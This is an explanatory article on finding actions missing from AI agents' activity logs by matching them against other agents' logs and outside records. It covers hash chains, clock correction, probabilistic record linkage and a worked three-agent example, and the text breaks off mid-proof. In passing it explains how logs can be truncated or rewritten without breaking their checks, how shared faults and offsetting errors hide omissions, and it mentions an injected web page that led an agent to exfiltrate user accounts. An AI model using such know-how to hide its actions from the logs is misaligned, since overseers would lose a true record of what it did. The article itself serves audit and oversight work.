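# Finding missing entries in AI agents' activity logs by checking them against other agents' logs and shared records

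## What is a missing log entry, and why can one log not reveal it?

Cross-checking activity logs is a way to find actions that an AI agent took but that are missing from its own log. An investigator compares the agent's log with a second record of the same events, written by a different program or organisation, and looks for events that appear in only one of them. Financial auditors do much the same when they ask outsiders to confirm a payment and then look for it in a company's books. Cross-checking is needed because AI agents send emails, edit files and pass work to one another without a person watching each step, and whoever investigates a run afterwards may have little besides the log to go on.

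### Who writes an agent's log

A language model only produces text. An AI agent is a language model with a program around it, the harness, that turns some of that text into actions. To act, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool (a mail program, a database, a command line) and gives the details, such as an email's recipient and attachment. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. The tool may also be another agent.

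An activity log records what one agent did, received and sent during a run. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a sample entry for a single email. The entry lists a transaction number, the agent's name and version, the user it was working for, the tool, the recipient, the time, and a fingerprint of the attachment (a short code that changes if the file does).

The harness usually writes these entries. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that most approaches build the logging code into the software that runs the agent. A smaller group records traffic from outside, for instance at a gateway that tool calls must pass through. A gap in the log therefore mainly reflects what the harness did, and the model may have had no part in it. This also means the program being checked usually wrote the only record of its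 own work. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this problem, because in a courtroom what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it.

### Omissions, rewrites and fabrications

A log can be wrong in three ways. An omission is an interaction that is missing from a log that should contain it, for example when an agent sends four emails and the log lists three. A rewrite is an entry for a real event with false content, such as a failed software test logged as a pass. A fabrication is an entry for something that never happened, such as a sentence attributed to the model that it never produced.

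Auditing standards have long distinguished occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) from completeness (whether all the events were recorded), and Zhao applies the distinction to agents. Fabrications are failures of occurrence and omissions are failures of completeness. Omissions are harder to find than fabricated or rewritten entries because they leave no entry for a sceptical reader to question.

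Even a log with no missing entries can be of little use if its entries lack detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the call. The paper therefore measures both coverage, which is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all, and the share of needed details kept for each action.

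### Why entries go missing

Some events never reach the log. Dai and colleagues found an example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. SWE-agent can handle only one tool call at a time, so if a model puts more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects them all and tells the model to send just one. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call has an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The researchers found such unlogged rejections in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The software was running as released, and nobody had tampered with it. Each log looked complete and orderly, and every entry in it was true.

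Other entries are created and later lost. Syslog is a standard way for computers to send log messages to a central collector, and *The Syslog Protocol* (Gerhards, 2009) describes several ways those messages can be lost or cut short. Network congestion can drop a message, and a full queue can force the sender to discard some. A receiver may shorten or discard a message that is too long, and administrators have mistakenly set machines to send to the wrong collector. A sender that discards a message can notify the collector, but a message lost by an unreliable network may leave no sign of the loss. A harness that sends its entries over a network to a central store runs the same risks. Entries can also vanish from storage hours or years later. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an hour of a server's log disappears when a firm moves its data to a new system.

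Entries can also be removed after they are written. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that an intruder has good reason to delete the newest entries, since those cover the period just before the break-in. Routine clean-up also removes data, under rules on how long an organisation may keep it. Good design can make this clean-up visible. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises and logs agents' tool calls, the clean-up erases the contents of old rows but keeps the rows, and adds a new row recording that it ran.

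Finally, an event may lie outside what the log was meant to cover. Wang and colleagues found that existing approaches record an agent's own model and tool calls extensively but capture interactions between agents less consistently. Nian and colleagues add that retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing or only faintly recorded. This matters a good deal for cross-checking, because handoffs and messages are the events that have an agent at both ends. Such a gap is not strictly an omission, since the log was never meant to hold the event, but it looks the same to an investigator, who therefore needs to establish the log's intended scope first.

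Of these causes, only deliberate removal implies intent. Loss in transit is normally an accident, though Gerhards notes that an attacker may intercept and discard messages to hide what he is doing. Narrow scope is a design decision, usually made for ordinary reasons. Events that never reached the log may have been left out by accident or on purpose. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues altered another programming harness, aider, to leave the model's reply out of its own record while it ran, which produced the same kind of gap that SWE-agent produces by accident. An investigator therefore needs to know why an entry is missing to say anything about intent.

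### What a log can show about its own gaps

The simplest safeguard is to number the entries. In syslog, the optional counter starts at 1 and rises with each message, so a stored log that runs 1, 2, 4, 5 is missing message 3. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, 2010) extends this safeguard by having the sender also transmit signed blocks that list the fingerprints of its numbered messages. A reviewer can use those blocks to work out which messages were sent but never arrived. A gap in the numbers indicates a missing message only if the whole numbered series goes to one collector.

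Numbering the entries can reveal one deleted from the middle of a log, but little else. The harness numbers each entry as it writes it. SWE-agent never wrote entries for the replies it refused, so a counter would have shown no gap. The syslog counter goes back to 1 when logging restarts, so losing the last few messages before a restart leaves no gap either. Anyone who can edit a log kept as a plain file can also renumber its entries to hide a deletion.

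Hash chains make edits to a log detectable. A hash function computes the kind of fingerprint described above from any piece of data. In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes or deletes an entry in the middle, the next entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch.

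In the notation that Ma and Tsudik use, with M for an entry's content, Y for its fingerprint and H for the hash function:

Yᵢ = H(Mᵢ ‖ Yᵢ₋₁)

The bars mean that the two items are joined end to end. If someone deletes the third entry from a log of five, the fourth still carries a fingerprint that was computed using Y₃. The checker now has only Y₂ to put into the formula, so the fingerprint it computes won't match the recorded one.

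The same formula does not protect against deletions from the end of the log, because Yᵢ depends only on entry i and everything before it. If someone deletes the last fifty entries, every remaining fingerprint is still correct, and the log is indistinguishable from one that was always shorter. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that work on genetic designs, states that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain".

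*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) reports a test of deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The checks caught none of the deletions when the log had no numbering or chaining, and nine when it had a hash chain. Deleting the second-to-last event broke the chain because the last event carried a fingerprint that depended on it. The missed deletion must therefore have been the last event, which has no successor.

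In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) tested larger cuts on a chain of 600 entries, shortening it once to 550 and once to 350. The chain alone could not reveal either cut. An outside party's copy of the fingerprint at entry 400 revealed the cut to 350, because entries 351 to 400 were missing. It did not reveal the cut to 550, because the copy protects the log only up to entry 400 and all the deleted entries came later.

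An outside copy can also expose a rewritten log. Someone with full control of the log can rewrite it from any point and recompute all the later fingerprints, so the new chain still passes verification. *BioFirewall* and *aiAuthZ* both describe this weakness in their own designs and provide for publishing the latest fingerprint where the operator cannot change it.

None of this reveals an event that was never recorded. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving aider a hash chain over its own record. They altered the harness to leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified in all 28. They tested only one harness, but the result does not depend on the harness, because the record was already false when it entered the chain and had not changed since.

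Cryptographers knew this limit from the start. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey promised to protect only the entries a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. Kelsey later warned in an email that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Travis H. (2006) passed this warning on to a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*.

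More careful logging could help to some extent. Nian and colleagues observe that a record alone cannot show whether a step never occurred or occurred without leaving an entry, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run. A start marker without an end marker would at least be suspicious. But the same harness writes the markers, and if it fails to log a phase at all, both markers will be missing.

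Zhao gives a short proof that a log alone cannot show whether every email an agent sent was approved. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends emails a and b, and a person has approved both. In the other, it sends a, b and c, nobody has approved c, and the log leaves c out. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Every email had approval" is wrong in the second history and "some email lacked approval" is wrong in the first, so the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains do not change this, since they would be identical too.

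The proof assumes that the agent and its operators can drop an event without leaving any trace of it elsewhere in the log. In real logs, a later entry may refer to an event that is missing, but auditors can't rely on this happening.

### The second record

An interaction has at least two parties. For example, an agent's email passes through a mail gateway, and a request from one agent arrives at another. If the other party keeps its own record, an event missing from the first log may still appear in the second.

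The idea is older than AI agents. Maniatis and Baker's *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* describes networks of computers with no central log. Each machine records its own dealings with the others, so the log of the whole system exists only as scattered fragments. In one example, machine A asks machine B to store some data, B agrees, and B later denies having it. A cannot rely on B's log to prove its case, and an arbiter has no reason to trust A's. In the paper's design, each machine gives the others a short digest of its log as a commitment to the contents, which becomes important when a counterpart might lie.

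Zhao's worked case, invented for teaching, shows the comparison in its simplest form. A firm supplies its agent's log for March, with a valid signature and an intact hash chain. The log contains three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Checking the log alone could not have revealed the fourth. The gateway's record doesn't explain why the log lacks that email. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

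Second records come from three places:

- The logs of counterpart agents. If one agent hands a task to another, the receiving agent's log should show it arriving.
- The records of tools and outside services, such as a mail gateway, a database, or the company that serves the language model.
- Transcripts of the messages themselves, which a shared queue or message board may keep independently of the agents that use it.

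Finding missing entries by comparing logs requires a second record, which often does not exist. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

The second log's errors must also be independent of the errors in the first. Two agents that run on the same harness share its logging software. If that software drops a certain kind of message, it drops it from both logs, so the logs will agree even though both are incomplete. Suppose each of two logs omits one interaction in ten. If the omissions are independent, both logs will omit the same interaction about one time in a hundred. If the omissions share a single cause, both logs will omit the same one in ten interactions, and comparing them will reveal none of the missing entries.

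## How are two records of the same interactions matched?

To find an entry missing from a log, an investigator first has to work out which entries in two records describe the same interaction. The records often contain little information that links their entries. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a tianpan.co blog post for software engineers, follows the request "send the Q2 report to my CFO" through a typical system. The chat window, the agent's harness, the email tool and the email provider all log the request, but each uses its own identifier and none records the others'. Their clocks may also differ by several hundred milliseconds. Engineers then have to match entries by user and approximate time, which sometimes pairs the wrong ones without warning.

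Matching takes seven steps:

1. List the types of entry that should have a partner, and the record in which each partner should appear.
2. Convert all the records to the same fields.
3. Correct for differences between clocks.
4. Pair the entries that share an identifier.
5. Pair the remaining entries by content and time.
6. Allow each entry to belong to only one pair.
7. Report the entries left over in each record.

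In an invented example, three agents (a planner, a researcher and a buyer) order desk lamps for an office. They exchange eight messages through a shared queue, and the buyer makes two payments to suppliers through a payment API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). The table shows the time that each record gives for each of these ten interactions. A dash means that the agent took no part in the interaction. For simplicity, messages arrive instantly.

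| No. | Interaction | Queue or payment API | Planner's log | Researcher's log | Buyer's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner asks researcher for quotes | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | 09:59:20 | – |
| 2 | Researcher asks planner how many lamps | 10:00:50 | 10:00:50 | 10:00:10 | – |
| 3 | Planner answers "twenty" | 10:01:15 | 10:01:15 | 10:00:35 | – |
| 4 | Researcher replies with supplier A's quote | 10:02:10 | 10:02:10 | 10:01:30 | – |
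| 5 | Researcher replies with supplier B's quote | 10:02:50 | **missing** | 10:02:10 | – |
| 6 | Planner tells buyer to order from both | 10:03:30 | 10:03:30 and 10:03:40 | – | 10:03:30 |
| 7 | Buyer pays supplier A £240 | 10:04:00 | – | – | 10:04:00 |
| 8 | Buyer pays supplier B £310 | 10:04:20 | – | – | **missing** |
| 9 | Buyer tells planner that both orders are paid | 10:04:45 | 10:04:45 | – | 10:04:45 |
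| 10 | Planner tells researcher the job is finished | 10:05:10 | 10:05:10 | 10:04:30 | – |

The researcher's clock runs 40 seconds slow. The planner's log lacks one reply, and the buyer's log lacks its second payment. The planner's log also shows the order to the buyer twice. The planner's harness received no confirmation from the queue after the first attempt, so it sent the message again ten seconds later. Both copies carried the same identifier, and the queue discarded the second. An investigator has to rebuild this table from five separate records.

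### Preparing the records

Many log entries have no counterpart in another record. For example, when the planner's model compares two quotes, nobody else takes part, so no other record should contain the comparison. Wang and colleagues sort what agents' logs capture into the course of a whole run, individual calls to models and tools, and communication with other agents or components. Calls and communication have counterparts, so those are the entries to list. In the lamp example, each message should appear in the sender's log, the queue and the receiver's log, and each payment should appear in the buyer's log and the payment API's record. The ten interactions, eight messages and two payments, should therefore produce 8 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 28 entries.

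The investigator then converts every record to the same five fields: the parties, the direction, the type of interaction, a fingerprint of the content, and the time. A single message may appear as "sent to agent 2" in one log and "received from main" in another, and both should become "planner to researcher".

Text needs cleaning too. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015), a tutorial for medical researchers, recommends putting all text in the same case, removing punctuation and extra spaces, and writing dates in one format. Logs have to be cleaned before anyone computes fingerprints, because one extra space changes the whole fingerprint. But cleaning can make different events look the same. For example, removing all punctuation turns a payment of £1.50 into a payment of £150.

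Records also divide events differently. One harness may write a model's reply and its tool calls as a single entry, while another gives each its own entry. Dai and colleagues, who compared agents' records with an outside ledger, divided everything into small units, each containing one piece of the agent's text, the details of one tool call, or one tool's output. Each log format needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. These rules are short, but someone has to write or update one whenever a new harness joins the system or an existing one changes its format.

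### Correcting the clocks

Suppose the investigator skips this step and pairs the researcher's entries with the planner's whenever their times are within five seconds of each other. Five of the researcher's six entries then have no match, even though the planner's log contains those messages. The sixth, supplier B's quote, is the only message missing from the planner's log, but it appears to have a match. The slow clock stamped it 10:02:10, and the planner's log has supplier A's quote from the researcher at the same time.

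The investigator can measure the clock error using pairs of entries already known to match, usually because both carry the same message identifier. The researcher's log and the queue have six messages in common, and the log's time is 40 seconds behind the queue's for each one, so the investigator adds 40 seconds to every time in the log.

Real messages take time to arrive, which complicates the measurement. If the researcher's clock is slow by θ seconds and each message takes d seconds to arrive, then:

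- for messages from planner to researcher, time received − time sent = d − θ
- for messages from researcher to planner, time received − time sent = d + θ

An investigator needs messages in both directions to tell a slow clock from a slow network. Suppose agent B's clock is 40 seconds slow and each message takes 2 seconds to arrive. Subtracting the logged sending time from the logged receipt time gives −38 seconds for a message from A to B and 42 seconds for one from B to A. Half the gap between these differences is the clock error, 40 seconds, and their average is the delay, 2 seconds. This works only if messages take equally long in both directions. Taking the median over many pairs of messages is safer than using one pair, since a single late delivery would distort the result. A clock may also drift over a long run, so the investigator should repeat the measurement at intervals.

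If the logs share no identifiers, a few messages with long and distinctive text can serve as the pairs known to match. Investigators sometimes have to reconstruct the times, as METR, which evaluates AI models, did in 2026 when it traced messages among about 1,200 agents.

### Pairing entries that share an identifier

When both logs record the queue's message identifier, entries can be paired by looking up the same identifier in each log. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, which deals with records such as hospital admissions, explains that this kind of exact matching rarely joins the records of two different people but misses true pairs whenever an identifier is wrong or absent. In agents' logs, it may miss many pairs at once, because a harness that fails to copy the identifier will usually fail to copy it for every message.

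An identifier also has to be unique across all the logs. If each agent numbers its own messages from 1, message 7 in one log may be unrelated to message 7 in another. Correctly paired entries can still differ, as when two entries for the same payment show £310 and £31. After pairing entries, the investigator should therefore compare their remaining fields and report any conflict, since one entry may have been rewritten.

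Matching is best planned before the run. The site tianpan.co recommends creating one transaction identifier when the user makes a request and having every part of the system write it into its own log. An investigator who starts after the run has to rely on whatever identifiers already exist.

### How often chance supplies a false partner

Entries without identifiers can be paired if they happened at about the same time, but this fails when similar events are frequent, because an unrelated entry will often fall inside the time window. Physicists face the same problem when they ask whether a signal in a gravitational-wave detector and a disturbance in a nearby sensor have a common cause or coincided by chance. *A Coincidence Null-Test for Poisson-Distributed Events* (Essick, Mo and Katsavounidis, 2020) gives a formula for the probability of such a coincidence.

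Suppose similar events occur independently at an average rate of λ per second. The chance that none occurs in a period of t seconds is e^(−λt). A search that looks w seconds before and after an entry covers 2w seconds, so the chance of finding at least one unrelated event is:

P(false partner) = 1 − e^(−2λw)

At six similar events a minute, λ is 0.1 per second. The chance of a false match is then 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, with a window of ±5 seconds, and 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, with a window of ±0.5 seconds. If 100 entries were missing their true matches, the wider window would still pair about 63 of them with unrelated events, and the investigator would miss those omissions.

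The main reason to correct the clocks carefully is that a narrow time window can reject true pairs when the clocks differ. If they still differ by two seconds, a window of ±0.5 seconds will reject most of the true pairs.

The formula assumes a constant rate, which is often wrong for messages. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues (2015) note in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* that people's online messages come in bursts with long silences between them. Agents may well do the same, for example when a planner hands out several tasks at once. During a burst of 30 similar messages a minute, even the window of ±0.5 seconds has a 39% chance of containing a false partner. An investigator should therefore use the rate around the entry, since the average for the whole run may be far too low.

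Matching records by time works much better when combined with other evidence. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that links what an agent's model writes to what the computer does next, although the two records share no identifier. The tool looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply. It also checks that the program taking the action was started, directly or indirectly, by the agent's own program, and that file names, web addresses or commands in the reply reappear in the action. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a programming agent to send out a file of user accounts, and the tool combined 521 raw events from the attack into 37 linked ones. The evaluation measured the tool's effect on speed and included three case studies, but it did not measure how many links were wrong.

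### Weighing several kinds of evidence

*AgentSight* uses several clues, but an investigator also needs to know how much weight to give each one. Statisticians worked out how to do this for census and medical records, which often list the same person with a misspelt name or an old address. The standard method, from Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), is for records of "persons, objects or events", so it also covers interactions.

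The method compares two entries field by field and needs two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when the entries describe the same interaction.
- u is the probability that it agrees when they describe different interactions.

Asher, Resnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage*, write the resulting weights as follows:

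- if the field agrees, weight = log₂(m / u)
- if the field disagrees, weight = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

A field that agrees in most true pairs and few false ones gets a large positive weight for agreement. A pair's score is the sum of the weights of all its fields. Each extra point doubles how strongly the observed pattern favours a true pair.

The next table applies this to messages in a ten-minute run, using illustrative values of m and u. For the time field, u is roughly 2%, the chance that two unrelated entries in such a run fall within five seconds of each other. The 63% above is much higher because it is the chance that at least one unrelated entry falls in the window, rather than one particular entry.

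| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | 0.99 | 0.25 | +2.0 | −6.2 |
| Content fingerprint | 0.90 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Time within 5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.5 | −3.3 |

If the parties, times and fingerprints all agree, the score is 17.3. If only the times differ, which could mean a late delivery or a second message with the same words, the score is 8.5. If only the fingerprints differ, as might happen when one log holds a summary, the score is 4.2. If only the parties agree, the score is −4.6.

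The investigator decides which pairs match by comparing their scores with two thresholds. If the thresholds are 10 and 0, the investigator accepts the pair that scores 17.3, rejects the one that scores −4.6, and reviews the two in between by hand. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates the investigator is willing to accept, a rule of this form leaves the fewest pairs to review.

A pair with a given score is less likely to be a true match in large logs than in small ones. Two logs of ten entries have 100 possible pairs, of which at most ten are true. A score of 4.2 favours a true pair by about 18 to 1, which raises the probability from 10% to about 66%. Two logs of 1,000 entries have a million possible pairs, of which at most 1,000 are true, so the same score raises the probability to only about 2%. In these larger logs, a pair that scores 17.3 would still be more than 99% likely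 to be true.

Fellegi and Sunter derive the thresholds from the chosen error rates, although Asher and colleagues remark that the theory gives no guidance on where to set them. The derivation requires good values of m and u, and in practice people set thresholds by looking at borderline pairs. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, researchers working with hospital records tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30, reviewed the links that each produced, and settled on 21.5. Agreement on a patient's health service number was worth 16.5 points, while agreement on sex, which happens by chance half the time, was worth 0.8.

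### Where the weights come from, and where they mislead

An investigator can estimate m from entries already matched by identifier, by checking how often their other fields agree. Sayers and colleagues describe a project that did this with patient records linked by hospital or health service number. If the year of birth disagreed in 5% of those pairs, m for that field would be 0.95. The investigator can estimate u from how often randomly chosen pairs agree, because nearly all possible pairs are false matches. The estimate of m may be too high for agents' logs, though, because entries without identifiers may come from older or less carefully written software, which is also more likely to garble the other fields.

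Agreement on a rare value is stronger evidence of a match than agreement on a common one. Asher and colleagues point out that about eight times as many Americans are named Jane as Jana, so agreement on Jana is stronger evidence. Likewise, a payment of £310.47 in both log entries is much stronger evidence than the word "done" in both. Fellegi explains in *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* that disagreement on a reliable field is also strong evidence against a match. A missing value should not count for or against a match.

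Adding the weights assumes that the fields err independently, and they often don't. Records of two different people called Mary will almost certainly also match on sex, so counting both fields in full overstates the evidence. In the lamp example, every payment goes from the buyer to the payment API, so if two entries are both payments, matching parties add no further evidence. Fellegi suggests combining such fields into one.

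Large logs also make it impractical to compare every pair. Two logs of 100,000 entries have ten billion possible pairs. The usual solution is to compare only entries that agree on something, such as the same two agents in the same ten minutes. This misses a true pair if one of those fields contains an error, so Asher and colleagues recommend several passes, each with a different restriction. With these restrictions, computing power is seldom an obstacle. Splink, free software from the UK Ministry of Justice (MoJ), uses a version of this method. MoJ Analytical Services' *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* says it can link a million records on a laptop in about a minute. The ministry uses it to link people's records across prisons, probation and the courts, according to MoJ's *Splink Master Record*.

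Most of this experience is with records about people, and error rates from hospitals or courts may not apply to agents' logs. A hospital rarely has hundreds of patients with the same name and date of birth, but an agent may send the same one-word message hundreds of times in an hour.

### One partner for each entry

If an agent sends "approved" three times and the other log contains it once, a careless comparison will match all three entries to that one entry and report nothing missing. Each entry should therefore belong to only one pair, a rule that Dai and colleagues adopted in a stricter version of their checks. In *Evaluating bias due to data linkage error in electronic healthcare records*, the researchers accepted the highest-scoring pair for each record if it passed the threshold, and broke ties in favour of the earliest record.

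Matching the entries with the closest times first can produce false gaps when messages repeat. Suppose one log shows the same message leaving at 0 and 4 seconds, and the other shows it arriving at 3 and 7 seconds. The program joins 4 with 3 because they are closest. The remaining entries, at 0 and 7 seconds, are too far apart for a five-second window, so the program reports two gaps that don't exist. Choosing the pairs that give the best overall result joins 0 with 3 and 4 with 7, leaving no entry unmatched. A rule that no message may arrive before it leaves would also prevent the mistake, as long as the clocks are right.

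Even with this rule, the comparison may identify the wrong message as missing. If an entry is matched to the wrong partner, its true partner is left unmatched. The number of unmatched entries may then be correct even though the investigator is looking into the wrong event.

The last step is to list the unmatched entries on both sides. In the lamp example, supplier B's quote is in the queue and the researcher's log but not in the planner's log. The payment API's record contains a £310 payment that the buyer's log lacks. These are the two empty places among the 28. A search in the opposite direction, from the agents' logs to the outside records, finds only the planner's second attempt to send the order, so an investigator who searched only in that direction would have missed both omissions.

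### When one event does not produce one entry

The planner's second attempt is an extra entry for an interaction already in the logs. Harnesses often resend a message when they get no confirmation, so the investigator should group attempts that share an identifier before matching them. Grouping by content alone is risky because two logged payments of £240 to one supplier within ten seconds could be one payment with a retry, or the supplier could have received the money twice. The investigator can tell which happened only from the payment API's record.

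A queue with a size limit may split a long report into three parts, so the sender's log has one entry and the queue has three. Joining the parts in order before computing the fingerprint solves this, unless a part is missing. Then the fingerprints don't match, and the whole report appears to be missing even though the queue has two of its three parts. It helps to compare the parts with the sender's text before reporting the message as missing.

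Some harnesses store a summary of a message rather than its text, so the fingerprints don't match. If the wording differs only slightly, the investigator can measure similarity by counting the letters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Sayers and colleagues give the example of "Steele" and "Steel", which differ by one letter out of six and so have a similarity of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This method handles typing errors and slightly shortened text, but not paraphrase. "Supplier B wants £310" and "the second quote came to 310 pounds" mean the same thing but share little wording. Amounts, file names and web addresses usually survive a summary, so it makes sense to compare them separately. A person, or perhaps a language model, has to judge the rest.

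Two records may count the same batch of calls differently. If a model requests three tool calls in one reply, the model provider records one reply and the tools record three calls. A payment service may likewise accept one request that contains twenty payments. The investigator should break each batch into the smallest unit that both records contain. The investigator should also check whether the calls ran. When SWE-agent refuses a reply with several tool calls, the calls appear in an outside record of the model's replies, but the tools never receive them. The tools' records are therefore correct to not include these calls, and only the harness's log has a gap.

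### The cheaper check on totals

Comparing totals takes far less work than matching entries. An investigator can compare the number of messages one agent sent with the number another received, or the number of calls in an agent's log with the number on the provider's bill. This works even when the records contain no message text or shared identifiers. In the lamp example, the payment API charged for two payments, but the buyer's log shows one. The investigator can learn more by adding up the amounts. The supplier payments total £550 in one record and £240 in the other, so if only one payment is missing, it must be for £310.

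But errors in opposite directions can cancel. The planner took part in all eight messages that passed through the queue, and its log contains eight message entries. The totals agree although supplier B's quote is missing, because the retry added an entry and the omission removed one:

entries in the log = true interactions − omissions + extra entries
8 = 8 − 1 + 1

If two records have equal totals, omissions and extra entries are equally numerous, but there could be none of each or fifty of each. If the totals differ by three, there are at least three errors.

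Errors are less likely to cancel out when messages are counted in smaller categories. The planner's log has five sent messages and three received, while the queue has four of each, so comparing sent and received totals separately reveals both errors. If the planner's log had also recorded supplier A's quote twice, both received totals would have been four, and the comparison would have revealed only the error in the sent messages.

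Totals can also differ when nothing is wrong. A message that leaves just before midnight and arrives just after it falls on different days in the two logs. A provider may bill for a batch as one call, or charge for failed attempts that the harness groups together. As in full matching, the investigator first has to settle the time period and the unit of counting. Comparing totals takes little work, so an organisation can do it for every log each day and match entries in full whenever the totals differ. It should also match a random sample of the logs whose totals agree, because errors can cancel out and leave the totals equal.

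## What does an unmatched entry prove?

An unmatched entry shows that two records disagree, but not which is wrong. If agent A's log lists a message to agent B and B's log does not, B's log may lack a real message or A's log may contain an invented one. Even the £310 payment missing from the buyer's log could, in principle, be a charge the payment company made up.

European regulators face the same problem with financial trades. EU law often requires both parties to report a trade, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tracks how often the two reports disagree. For short-term loans of cash and securities, ESMA's *SFTR Data Quality indicators* (2025) classes a late report as an error by the firm responsible for it, but a report with no matching report as misreporting by "one of" the two parties, without specifying which. For similar discrepancies in derivatives, ESMA's *2025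 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) concludes that regulators will probably have to contact both parties.

### Partners that the other record does not hold

An entry may be unmatched because the other record was never meant to contain the interaction. ESMA's test for missing partners therefore counts only loans that both sides must report.

The matching entry in the other record may also have expired. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigating employees' unapproved use of AI tools. She says firewall records of connections to AI services are likely to disappear first and are often gone before her team arrives. Some clients also discover that they never logged events they thought they had. She gives no figures, but her account shows how a real call can look invented,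 as when an agent's log lists it in March and the firewall's surviving records begin in April. The investigator should therefore find the oldest surviving entry in each record and the rule for deleting old ones. Expiry removes everything before a certain date, so it doesn't explain a gap between surviving entries.

Some systems save space by keeping only a sample of their entries. If two systems each independently keep a random tenth, about 90% of the entries in each will have no match in the other, even though nothing is wrong. If both systems choose by the same rule from a shared identifier, they keep the same tenth, and sampling leaves no entries unmatched. The systems' settings should show which method they use. If the settings are unavailable, the investigator can look at which kinds of interaction are missing. Random sampling removes roughly the same share of every kind, while a software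 fault or deliberate deletion is more likely to affect them unevenly.

Logs can also cover different periods. If A's log stops at 10:05 and B's at 10:10, messages in the last five minutes of B's log will have no matching entries in A's. The investigator should compare only the period that both logs cover. A message sent just before the end of that period may have arrived after it, so entries close to the end remain unchecked.

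### Failed matches and lost messages

A failed match usually leaves two unmatched entries, one in each record, whereas an omission leaves only one. An investigator who finds an unmatched entry should therefore look for a similar one in the other record before suspecting anyone.

ESMA found several causes of failed matches in reports of share trades. Some firms' software removed leading zeros from a transaction code while the other party's software kept them, so the codes did not match. Other reports failed because the two sides' times differed by more than the one second allowed. ESMA attributes differences of under seven seconds to network delay and differences of around an hour to badly synchronised clocks.

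Identifiers can also fail because software reuses them. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, studied records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Its websites run on many small programs, called microservices, that call one another to answer each user's request. Each call should have its own number. In one of the paper's examples, a program gives the same number to three calls, two to program C and one to program D, so five log entries share that number. If C then calls another program, nobody can tell which of the two calls to C led to that call.

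A message may also leave one agent and never reach the other, in which case both logs are correct. If the messages pass through a queue that records deliveries as well as arrivals, its record can show whether this happened. Without such a record, a repeated message may be evidence of a loss, since a sender that got no confirmation may have tried again, and a receiver still waiting for an answer may have repeated its question. Network faults also tend to affect many messages at once, so a loss in transit is more plausible if other agents' messages went missing in the same minute.

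### Omission or fabrication

If the investigator rules out these explanations, either one log is missing a real interaction or the other contains an invented one. Later events often show which. In the lamp example, supplier B's quote is missing from the planner's log, but 40 seconds after the researcher sent it, the planner told the buyer to order from both suppliers. If that order included supplier B's price and the planner had no other way to learn it, the planner must have received the quote.

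An invented interaction should have no consequences, such as a changed file, a payment, or a later message that depends on it. But finding no consequences is weaker evidence than finding some, because many real messages have none either. If an agent's log contains an unmatched "thanks", later events are unlikely to show whether the agent sent it.

Even an entry for something that never happened may have an innocent cause. If a harness logs each message just before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves an entry for a message that was never sent. If it logs each message after sending it, a crash can leave a sent message with no entry. Some harnesses could instead write one entry before sending and another afterwards. An investigator who finds the first entry without the second then knows that it is uncertain whether that message was sent.

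### The last message

Two honest agents with working logs can still disagree about the last message between them. Suppose the planner sends the researcher "the job is finished" over an unreliable network and then shuts down. The planner's log will be the same whether or not the message arrived. If the researcher's log lacks the message, the network may have lost it, or the researcher's harness may have received it and failed to log it.

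If the researcher acknowledges the message, the planner can confirm that it arrived, but the researcher can't confirm that the acknowledgement arrived. The planner could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then it couldn't confirm that its own reply arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two generals who must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture.

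A short proof shows that if the network can lose messages, sending more of them does not help two agents ensure that either both mark a job as settled or neither does.

1. Take an exchange in which every message arrives and both agents mark the job as settled.
2. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so that agent marks the job as settled either way.
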